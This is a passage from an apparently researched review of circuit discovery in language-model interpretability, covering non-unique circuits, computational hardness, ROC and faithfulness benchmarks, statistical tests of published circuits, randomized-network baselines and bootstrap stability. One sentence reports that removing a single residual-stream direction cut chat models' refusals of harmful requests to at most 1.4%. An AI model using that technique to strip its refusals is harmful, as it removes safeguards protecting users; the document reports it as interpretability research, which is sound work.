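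Other work on language models also suggests that there can be more than one circuit to find. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that, on half of the predictions where its repair procedure succeeded, the model had more than one set of components that could produce the answer alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

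Chen and colleagues, whose experiments varied the order of ACDC's tests, also prove that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Each edge adds a vector to a running total, and there are so many possible sets of edges (GPT-2 small has about 4 × 10³⁸ sets of just ten) that many different sets must have nearly the same total. If the model scores its answer clearly above the alternatives, sets with nearly the same total give the same answer. The proof establishes that such circuits exist, but not how many there are in a particular trained model or how likely a search is to find them.

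### A case where the smallest set is unique

He and colleagues found much less ambiguity among attention heads. They studied IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differ from one another only in random seed. In each model, they took the 14 most influential heads and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts with different correct names. They counted a subset as sufficient if giving its heads their values from the other prompt makes the model assign the other prompt's name a higher probability than the original name more than 90% of the time.

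In each of the six models, exactly one subset of the smallest sufficient size passed. For the five seed models, He and colleagues also checked all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads and found only one sufficient pair in each. GPT-2 small needs three heads. Its trio is unique among the 14 candidates, but they did not test all 487,344 possible trios.

So a model can have many circuits under one description and a single smallest set under another. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads, only at the last position in the prompt, and there are far fewer pairs of heads than pairs of edges. Finding a unique pair of heads doesn't determine which edges bring information to them. Uniqueness also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, the smallest set in one model grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training, while the model's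 accuracy on the task stayed above 97%.

### Why no fast search can promise the smallest circuit

He and colleagues could check every subset because they had only 14 heads to search. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examine whether a better algorithm could avoid checking every subset. Their proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components.

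| Task | Same output on one given input | Same output on every possible input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (probably harder still) |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable | Fast | Open |

NP-complete means that a proposed circuit is quick to check, but no algorithm can find one quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. #P-complete is the corresponding class for counting problems. The search remains hard for shallow networks. A fast algorithm also cannot guarantee a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a small set of neurons to patch while the rest of the network keeps its corrupted values is also NP-complete.

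The proof of the first result encodes a known hard problem as a network. The problem is to decide whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. The network has an input neuron, an output neuron, one neuron for each person, and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron fires only if the neurons for both people fire, and the output neuron fires if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons do. A circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons can reproduce the output only if it contains the neurons for k people who all know one another, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also solve the original problem quickly.

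The same construction shows how the number of circuits can grow. With four people who all know each other and k = 3, the network has 12 neurons. Any three of the people give a smallest circuit of eight neurons, so there are four such circuits.

The third task in the table is easy because one can remove neurons one by one until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is indispensable to it. The circuit's other neurons may all be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, and argue that ACDC is well equipped to solve this kind of problem.

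ACDC tests every edge, and if removing more edges could only do more harm, a single pass would leave only necessary edges, because an edge that was necessary when tested would remain so as the circuit shrank. But in a real network, some edges work against the answer. ACDC may keep an edge because it offsets one of these, then later remove the opposing edge, leaving the first with nothing to offset.

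These are worst-case results, and trained networks might be easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also point out that redundancy makes a circuit easier to find, because there are more of them, but leaves more competing explanations. The results apply to searches over neurons in a transformer's MLPs, and only by analogy to searches over edges between heads. Either way, a fast search that returns 68 edges does not show that 60 would be too few, or that no other set of 68 would work.

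### Whether uniqueness is needed

One response, roughly that of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Some evidence supports this. In five chat models, He and colleagues cut refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4% by removing one direction from the residual stream. Someone who wants to change refusal needs only one direction that works, even if others would work too. Yavuz's groups of neurons also kept nearly the same pattern of effects when the question was rephrased, although many contained interchangeable parts.

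Prediction is a harder test because two circuits can agree on every ordinary input and disagree about what an intervention will do. In the XOR network, the circuit {h₁, h₂} implies that disabling h₂ will break the behaviour, but the full network still produces it using h₃. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured such disagreement among its alternative circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The pragmatic response therefore works for claims that an intervention has a certain effect, but fails for claims that a component is necessary or that the model has no other way to produce a behaviour. A safety argument may need claims of the latter kind.

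Stricter criteria can restore uniqueness, as the results on attention heads show, but some work better than others. Minimality fails whenever two components are interchangeable. Requiring the circuit to match the full network under interventions on individual components does better. Suppose two heads, A and B, each suffice for a behaviour. Disabling A destroys the behaviour in a circuit containing only A, but in the full network B takes over, so only the circuit with both heads passes. This requirement makes the circuit larger. If it covers interventions on every component, the circuit has to include every component that has any effect, which in a language model could be most of the network.

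An analyst could also get a unique answer by considering only a short list of candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such restrictions if the analyst reports them, but treats the resulting uniqueness as an assumption rather than a finding. It likewise argues that even if a network implements one true algorithm, as realists hold, the evidence still has to distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives.

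The remaining option, which the same paper recommends, is to report every circuit that passes. For the XOR network, the report would be h₁ with either h₂ or h₃. In a language model the list may be very long, because a group of only 12 neurons had up to 306 minimal subsets for a single question. Counting sufficient circuits is intractable in general, as is finding a small set of neurons that overlaps with all of them.

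It is more practical to sample circuits by repeating the search, as Chen and colleagues did by running ACDC with the edges tested in different orders. But every run uses the same greedy method, which may never find some circuits. An edge that appears in every run could therefore still be absent from a circuit that works equally well.

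## Tests with known answers, random circuits and untrained networks

Repeating a search shows how much its circuits vary, but not how many of their edges are wrong. To measure errors, researchers need something to compare a circuit with, and they have used networks whose circuit they already know, random circuits from the same network, and untrained networks.

### Recovering a known circuit

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC against reference circuits for five tasks. Researchers had worked out the circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring (the Python documentation task) by hand. The other two circuits belong to networks made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One program reverses a list, and the other computes, at each position, the proportion of items so far that are the letter x. Because the program determines the weights, researchers know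 which edges each network uses. The list-reversing network uses 15 and the proportion network uses 10.

At each threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of the reference edges that the search keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Plotting one against the other over many thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 1 for a perfect search and normally 0.5 for random guessing. Conmy and colleagues filled in removed edges either with values from a corrupted prompt or with zeros, and ran ACDC with either the KL divergence or the task's own score. (The KL divergence does not apply to the Tracr networks, whose outputs are not probabilities.) ACDC's areas were:

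| Task | Corrupted values, KL divergence | Corrupted values, task's own score | Zeros, KL divergence | Zeros, task's own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Tracr, proportion | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reverse | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

With corrupted values and the KL divergence, ACDC beat two older pruning methods on all three hand-made circuits. Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over components, had areas between 0.81 and 0.94. Head Importance Score for Pruning, which ranks components by gradients, had areas between 0.69 and 0.81. But on Greater-Than, switching from the KL divergence to the probability difference cut ACDC's area from 0.853 to 0.461, well below both other methods.

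A search can have an area below 0.5 without being worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve with the steps that give the smallest area. If a search produces only one point, the area is its true-positive rate times one minus its false-positive rate, so keeping a random half of the edges would give 0.25. The 0.200 for list reversal is a poor result, but it is not evidence that ACDC keeps wrong edges at a higher rate than correct ones.

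The Tracr results depend almost entirely on the patch. With zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. With corrupted values, it has at least one known problem. Some components of a compiled network depend only on an item's position, which is the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, so patching them changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the positions in the corrupted inputs to avoid this, and still got areas of 0.679 and 0.200. It would be a mistake to conclude that zeros are the better patch, because they lowered the area on all three hand-made circuits when ACDC used the KL divergence. (Edge Pruning also recovers both Tracr circuits perfectly, according to Bhaskar and colleagues.)

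### What a false-positive rate means at 32,000 edges

The area above a ROC curve equals the false-positive rate averaged over all levels of the true-positive rate. ACDC's area under the curve of 0.869 on IOI therefore corresponds to an average false-positive rate of 13.1%. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, of which 1,041 are in the IOI reference circuit and 31,882 are not. At a false-positive rate of 13.1%, a search would keep about 4,180 edges from outside the reference circuit. Even if it also kept all 1,041 reference edges, 80% of the edges it kept would be spurious. If it kept only half of the reference edges, 89% would be spurious.

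This average includes lenient thresholds that few people would use, and the stepped curve raises it further. A strict threshold can do far better. The Greater-Than search that kept 68 edges had a false-positive rate of zero, because all 68 were in the reference.

The calculation shows that only a small part of the ROC curve matters in practice. To keep half of the IOI reference edges with an FDR of 10%, a search could keep at most 58 edges outside the reference, a false-positive rate of 0.18%. That point is almost on the left-hand axis of the ROC plot, and the area under the curve hardly depends on the curve's shape there. Precision, the share of kept edges that are in the reference, would be more useful for comparing searches because it is one minus the spurious share.

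### When the reference is wrong

All of these rates are calculated as if the reference were correct. This is doubtful for the hand-made circuits, partly because people described them in terms of groups of heads. Conmy and colleagues made a list of edges for IOI by joining every head in one group to every head in the next, along with the MLPs. Many of the 1,041 edges are therefore in the reference because of the groups their heads belong to, whether or not each edge matters.

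The Docstring circuit shows how this distorts the error counts. Its reference has 37 edges, which the original researchers proposed but could not test, because they had no software for editing single edges. With τ = 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges, so at least 221 of them count as false positives, an apparent FDR of 86% or more. But the larger circuit is much closer to the full model:

| | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Score for the right name minus the best wrong one |
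| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The reference circuit on average prefers a wrong name. Some of the 221 edges must be useful, but the counts don't show how many. One "false positive" was real. ACDC kept a head in layer 1 that the original researchers had left out and later added because it improved their circuit. They had also listed two heads in layer 0 that are irrelevant to the task.

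A search can therefore look worse than it is if it finds real edges that people missed or leaves out unnecessary edges that they included. It can also look too good if it repeats their mistakes, which is quite possible when both patch the same kinds of prompts.

### InterpBench and MIB

Tracr's networks have known circuits but unusual weights. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that also have known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that InterpBench's makers write a program in RASP, a language whose operations match those of a transformer, and compile it with Tracr. They then train a new transformer to do the same computation with the same circuit. Its weights are closer to those of an ordinary trained network.

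Such networks are hard to make. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied the same training to 30 more programs and models, only 8 passed a check. According to the paper, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. A network trained to follow one tidy circuit may also have fewer backup heads and cancelling influences than a language model, so error rates on InterpBench could underestimate those on language models.

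*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, which records activations on many inputs without patching. It then uses regression to predict each component from earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. On 16 synthetic InterpBench cases and IOI, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG and much faster.

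The method never measures an effect on the output, but it can do this well in a network built around one program because most of the strong dependencies there probably belong to that program. A language model uses the same components for many things, so its strong dependencies may be unrelated to the behaviour under study. Yin and colleagues describe their result as a map of which components influence which others, and do not claim to recover the causal effect of each edge.

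This comparison measures accuracy by structural Hamming distance, which is the number of real edges a result misses plus the number of spurious edges it includes. For the 15-edge Tracr circuit, an empty result has a distance of 15, and so does a result with all 15 real edges and 15 spurious ones. Two methods with equal distances can therefore have very different false discovery rates.

The largest benchmark in the area relies mainly on another kind of score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods on trained models such as GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, whose true circuits nobody knows. They therefore measure circuit faithfulness. Let m be the model's raw score for the clean prompt's answer relative to the corrupted prompt's answer. For a circuit C in a network N,

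f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty circuit. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One measure is the area under f as size increases, which rewards methods for finding components that help the model. The other is the area between f and 1, which penalizes any departure from the full model, including doing better than it.

Both measures weight each percentage point of circuit size equally, so sizes below 1% of the edges, which include the Greater-Than reference circuit, make up only a hundredth of the range. MIB does include one network with a known IOI circuit, trained as in InterpBench. For this network, Mueller and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve over edges.

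Attribution methods, the family that includes EAP, and learned masks performed best on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which two further techniques were particularly effective: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour is unstable. This filtering is similar to a statistical test, since an edge with a large average effect and a larger standard deviation would fail one.

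A higher faithfulness score does not guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each search with 30 seeds and 100 prompts per seed, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. It counted how often the circuit with the better KL divergence performed worse on held-out prompts. In one pool of EAP-IG circuits, this happened in 24.4% of comparisons when removed edges carried values from other prompts, and in 46.2% when they carried average values. Choosing at random would give at most 50%.

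### Testing the published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the reference circuits themselves. They used the five above and one for induction, which an automated search by Conmy and colleagues had found in a two-layer model. They wrote three strict tests, each with a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it would mean |
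| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | The circuit does not perform like the model |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the network's score is unrelated to the full model's score | The rest of the network still has information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given circuit edge does more damage than removing an irrelevant edge, over 90% of the time | The edge is unnecessary |

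The independence test measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships. It then shuffles the full model's scores across prompts many times to estimate how large the statistic gets by chance.

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues needed to estimate how much removing an irrelevant edge changes the score, without knowing which edges of the circuit are irrelevant. They built "inflated" circuits by adding a random path from input to output, with at least one edge not already in the circuit. They assumed that the new path was irrelevant, removed one of its new edges, and recorded the average absolute change in the score. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than, and 1,000 times for the other circuits, to get a reference distribution. They counted an edge of the real circuit as unnecessary if the change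 from removing it exceeded significantly fewer than 90% of these values.

The test is applied to every edge, so the 5% level is divided by the number of edges (the Bonferroni correction). For Greater-Than, with 262 edges and 10,000 reference values, the cut-off is roughly 8,890, so an edge that does more damage than 88% of the random ones still counts as unnecessary. The correction limits the chance of wrongly calling an edge unnecessary, which makes it harder to prove any one edge unnecessary as the circuit grows. It does not limit the number of spurious edges in the circuit.

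The p-values also reflect only the random choice of added edges. All the measurements use the same prompts, so drawing more random paths would not show whether an edge's damage would be the same on new prompts.

### Which way the null hypotheses point

A circuit passes these three tests when the null hypothesis survives. The caption of Shi and colleagues' results table says the opposite, that a tick marks a rejected null. The p-values show that the caption is wrong: induction has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, while Greater-Than has a cross with 0.000. The appendix also says that retaining the null counts as passing. Read that way, the results are:

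| Circuit | Equivalence | Prompts on which the circuit beats the model | Independence | p-value for independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr, proportion | Passes by construction | – | Passes | 1.000 | Passes |
| Tracr, reverse | Passes by construction | – | Passes | 1.000 | Passes |
| Induction | Fails | 3% | Passes | 0.669 | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | 24% | Fails | 0.01 | Fails |
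| Greater-Than | Fails | 7% | Fails | 0.000 | Fails |
| Docstring | Fails | 10% | Fails | 0.01 | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the Docstring circuit passed the minimality test because the paper contradicts itself. The main text and the table report that it passed, but the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal and states that fewer than half of the Docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones.

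Each failure is informative because the data contradict the ideal. But the equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between circuit and model, so it fails a circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every prompt and passes one that is far better on half the prompts and far worse on the rest.

The passes are weaker evidence, because a test on few prompts has little power. A circuit that beats the model on only 30% of all prompts would still pass the equivalence test about nine times in ten if tested on 20 of them. Some of the samples were small. The list-reversal network has only six inputs (the orderings of 1, 2 and 3), and the induction data consist of 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

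The standard statistical way to show that two things are equivalent is to reverse the null hypothesis. The analyst starts from the hypothesis that the circuit differs from the model by more than a stated margin, and tries to reject that hypothesis. A small sample then makes it harder, rather than easier, to conclude that the circuit matches the model.

Another possible explanation for the induction circuit passing the minimality test is that the test partly repeats the search that produced the circuit. The search had already removed edges that made little difference when set to zero, and Shi and colleagues also set removed edges to zero.

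### How many edges the published circuits can lose

Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the reference circuits in order, starting with those whose removal did the least damage. They could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit (roughly 130 of 262) and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit (roughly 210 of 1,041) without making either circuit less faithful to the model. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, which they attributed to complications such as heads that work against the right answer.

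On Greater-Than, ACDC found a 68-edge circuit that was missing 194 of the reference circuit's edges. But a circuit of about 130 edges does as well as the full reference, so perhaps two-thirds of those 194 edges are unnecessary.

Calling these edges "surplus" means that the reference circuit works without them. The full model may still use some of them, for example if they belong to one of two routes that can replace each other. The half and the fifth are therefore only rough estimates of the share of spurious edges, but they are the most direct measurements of excess edges in hand-made circuits for GPT-2 small.

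### Comparison with random circuits

Even a poor circuit may be much better than chance. To compare published circuits with chance, Shi and colleagues built random circuits by following random paths from input to output until they had a set number of edges. The null hypothesis of their sufficiency test is that the published circuit is closer to the full model than at most 90% of random circuits. Rejecting this null supports the circuit, so a circuit cannot pass just because the sample is small. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the published circuit has to be closer to the full model than at least 96 of them.

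The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly closer to the model than random circuits containing 90% of its edges. The Docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. These are striking results for such small circuits, but the competition is weaker than it sounds. If a random circuit kept each edge with probability 0.9, it would include all 262 edges of the Greater-Than reference about once in a trillion draws. A random circuit can contain most of the network and still lack something essential. (Sampling whole paths gives different odds, but the same problem.)

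The sufficiency test also reveals little about spurious edges. Adding 1,000 irrelevant edges to a good circuit would barely change its output, so it would still outperform random circuits. Passing the test shows that a circuit contains enough of the right edges, but its false discovery rate could still be 80%.

A companion test, partial necessity, checks whether removing the circuit damages the network more than removing a random circuit of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, removal did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network, the difference was no longer significant for the Docstring circuit.

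In tests with larger random circuits on IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the published circuit. This happened when the removed parts were patched with values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were set to zero. Patching everything is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt, where its output doesn't strongly favour any answer. Patching only the circuit probably does more damage because the remaining components push the output towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone cannot establish how good a circuit is.

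### Searching a network that has learned nothing

Comparing a circuit with random circuits from the same trained network tests whether that circuit is special. To test whether the discovery method reports circuits when there are none to find, researchers can run the whole method on an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that apparently responded to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

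The paper reproduces this with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. It runs 300 film reviews through the network, summarizes each layer's activations by their main directions of variation, and tests whether each direction correlates with a review being positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. This is the easy case, since a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction should remove them.

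Correction does not help with the harder cases. In these experiments, the paper trained probes, which are simple models that try to read some property from a network's activations. It compared probes on the trained network with probes on 100 randomized copies:

- For sentiment in BERT, every layer of the trained network was far better than guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks.
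- For parts of speech in BERT, only the middle layers beat the randomized networks.
- For the location of named places in Pythia-160m, a small language model, the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After passing through randomized layers, the activations still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did beat this baseline.

In the third experiment, the embeddings beat guessing by about 100 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small requires only 4.67, so no plausible correction would remove a result like this. A correction shouldn't remove it, because the embeddings do contain information about places. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the later layers computed that information, because the p-value is correct only for the hypothesis that the activations contain no information about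 places.

Correcting for multiple tests deals only with chance findings. It does not help when the measured quantity differs from the one in the claim, when no explanation of the chosen type fits well, or when several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the last problem the deepest, and comparing with random networks does not solve it either.

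The paper's proposed test is simple. Choose a statistic T that measures how good an explanation is, such as circuit faithfulness. Apply the method to the real network to get T_obs, then apply it in the same way to B randomized networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 randomized networks does as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is 0.0099. The test controls the false positive rate for any number of randomized networks. One can randomize all the weights, reinitialize one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained version of the model, and each choice gives a different null hypothesis. For example, reinitializing one block tests whether the training of that block matters.

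### Applying the test to circuits

The paper's experiments are on probes, so its application to circuit discovery is a proposal. As evidence that circuits have the same problem, it cites the exhaustive study of toy networks by Méloux and colleagues, which found many incompatible explanations even for random networks.

KL divergence can be misleading when comparing trained and untrained networks. An untrained language model tends to give similar next-word probabilities whatever the prompt, so patching its activations changes little. Even an empty circuit may then have a KL divergence near zero, which makes the untrained network look better explained than the trained one. It would be fairer to compare circuits of the same size by the share of the gap between the empty circuit and the full network that each one closes.

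Conmy and colleagues had already tried a different version. They scrambled a trained network by permuting parts of its attention weights and its MLP biases, which disrupts what it has learned but preserves properties such as the typical size of its activations. They then searched this "reset" network for a subgraph that would reproduce the original network's output on the induction task. In principle, no such subgraph should exist.

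All three methods came much closer to the original output when they searched the trained network, so all of them respond to something learned in training. But with zero patching, Subnetwork Probing and the head-importance method also came closer to it on the reset network. Subnetwork Probing did so to some extent with corrupted values too. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

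A randomized network could also give a rough estimate of the number of spurious edges, much like Listgarten and Heckerman's shuffled data. One would run the search on the trained and randomized networks at the same threshold and compare how many edges it keeps in each. This assumes that irrelevant edges in a trained network behave like edges in a randomized one. That is doubtful, because trained components are often active for reasons unrelated to the task, and patching them can disturb the output more than patching components of a randomized network would.

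The p-value applies to the circuit as a whole. If half the edges in a trained network's circuit were spurious, the circuit could still score higher than any circuit from 100 randomized networks and have a p-value of 0.0099, the same as a circuit with no errors.

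## How far circuits change when the prompts are resampled

A p-value for a whole circuit does not show whether the same edges would be found with a different sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb.

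### The average effect and its estimate

The edge effect μₑ is the mean of S(e, x, x′) over the whole distribution of prompt pairs. A search estimates μₑ from a sample of those pairs, so an edge near the cut-off can be included in the circuit for one sample and excluded for another.

Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small was often about half the mean (a coefficient of variation of about 0.5). For EAP's estimates of the same effects, the coefficient was often above 1.

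They conclude that identifying a stable circuit from a finite sample is precarious. The averages can still be fairly precise. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the standard error of an average over 100 prompts is 5% of the mean, and with a coefficient of 1 it is 10%. An edge far above the cut-off stays in the circuit in both cases. But if the edges ranked 60th and 61st differ by 2%, 100 prompts are too few to order them reliably.

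### One hundred resampled datasets

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary with new data when only one dataset is available. The researcher draws n prompts at random with replacement from the original n, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then runs the whole search on the new dataset. Méloux and colleagues made 100 such datasets and searched them with EAP-IG. They also searched newly generated datasets and, for every task except subject–verb agreement, paraphrased prompts. For each condition, they computed the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's) and the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

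| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
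| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.440 | 0.300 |

The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on agreement is weak evidence of stability, because the search found a circuit with only one edge. The overall averages for the three conditions cover different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. Across the five rows with all three conditions, the average Jaccard index is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. On IOI, both Llama models were much less stable under the bootstrap than GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

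### Why new data look more stable than the bootstrap

A given prompt is left out of all n draws with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts. For a search based on averages, this loss of variety doesn't explain the lower overlap. If an edge's effect has variance σ² across prompts, the difference between its averages on two new datasets has variance 2σ²/n. The variance is almost exactly the same for two bootstrap datasets, because repeated prompts make each average noisier but shared prompts make the two averages more alike. With equal numbers of prompts, the bootstrap and new data should therefore give roughly the same overlap.

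The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 probably comes from some other difference between the experiments. On IOI, Llama-Instruct's circuits had an error of 0.69 on the original data, 0.69 under the bootstrap and 0.22 on new datasets. In all eight rows of the table, the bootstrap error is within 0.02 of the error on the original data, so resampling hardly changed the errors, although Méloux and colleagues take the high bootstrap errors as a sign that circuits generalize poorly to small changes in the data. The original IOI prompts, or the circuits EAP-IG found with them, must differ from the newly generated ones in some other way. If the new datasets were also larger, that alone would raise the overlap between their circuits. The gap is therefore poor evidence that circuits withstand new wording better than a new sample.

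### Changing the estimator and its settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed, ran seven configurations of the EAP family on Llama-Instruct, and compared each circuit with a median circuit for the seven. The other circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.53 to 0.96 with the median circuit on the agreement task, but the index fell as low as 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on Greater-Than.

These two figures come from very small circuits. The 0.071 comes from one shared edge between circuits of nine and six edges. The 0.086 comes from three shared edges between circuits of 10 and 28, which would score only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. The second comparison also changes two settings at once, since the smaller circuit uses the median score instead of the sum and corrupted values instead of average ones.

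A third circuit, which differs from the 28-edge one only in using corrupted values, helps separate the effects of the two changes. It has 16 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.571 with the 28-edge circuit. That equals 16/28, so the larger circuit contains all 16 edges. The 10-edge circuit shares only three edges with the 28-edge circuit, so it can share at most three with the 16-edge one, for a Jaccard index of at most 3/23, or 0.13. Replacing the sum with the median therefore changed most of the circuit, whereas replacing corrupted values with average ones only added edges.

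An even lower value, 0.016 for the ordinary Llama model on IOI, compares 7 edges with 448. The larger circuit contains all seven.

Some of these circuits also probably don't work. On IOI, the five Llama-Instruct circuits that used corrupted values had between 3 and 12 edges, yet all had an error of 0.69 and the same KL divergence to two digits. Perhaps none of them restored much of the behaviour. If so, their low overlap is weak evidence about how stable a working circuit would be.

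In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with random noise at nine strengths between 0.01 and 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Changing the strength changes μₑ itself, so more prompts would not remove this variation. (They also varied several settings together, which produced many more circuits.)

### The same overlap with and without a stable core

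Suppose a search always keeps the same 40 edges and keeps each of another 40 half the time, independently. Two circuits then share 40 + 40 × ¼ = 50 edges on average, and 40 + 40 × ¾ = 70 edges appear in at least one of them. The Jaccard index is about 50/70, or 0.71. A different search, with no edge that it always keeps, can give the same result:

| | Stable core | No stable core |
| --- | --- | --- |
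| Edges and their inclusion frequencies | 40 at 100%, 40 at 50% | 72 at 83% |
| Average circuit size | 60 | 60 |
| Average number of shared edges | 50 | 50 |
| Average number in either circuit | 70 | 70 |
| Jaccard index | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both cases would fall below the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose for a stable circuit, but in the first case two-thirds of a typical circuit is completely reproducible. The inclusion frequencies distinguish the two cases, and the bootstrap provides them without extra computation.

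Some evidence suggests that circuits in real models have a core. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC on a copying task, in which a Pythia model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to predict D. It drew three fresh sets of prompts for each of four word-frequency ranges and for a mixture of them. The average Jaccard index between circuits from different draws in the same condition was 0.795 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.385 in the largest (1.4 billion), so low overlap can occur with fresh prompts as well as with bootstrap resampling.

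Depending on the model, 57% to 82% of the edges that ACDC found in all five conditions appeared in all three draws, compared with about 1% of the edges it found in only one condition. Some of this difference is expected, because an edge has to be fairly stable to appear in all five conditions. Still, keeping only the edges found in most draws raised the circuits' accuracy by about five percentage points, which suggests that many of the inconsistent edges were noise.

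An unstable list of edges can also produce a stable result if a later step averages over them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from learned features in Gemma-2-2B and combines them into steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The sycophancy circuits built from two sets of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.58, but their steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 (identical directions would give 1).

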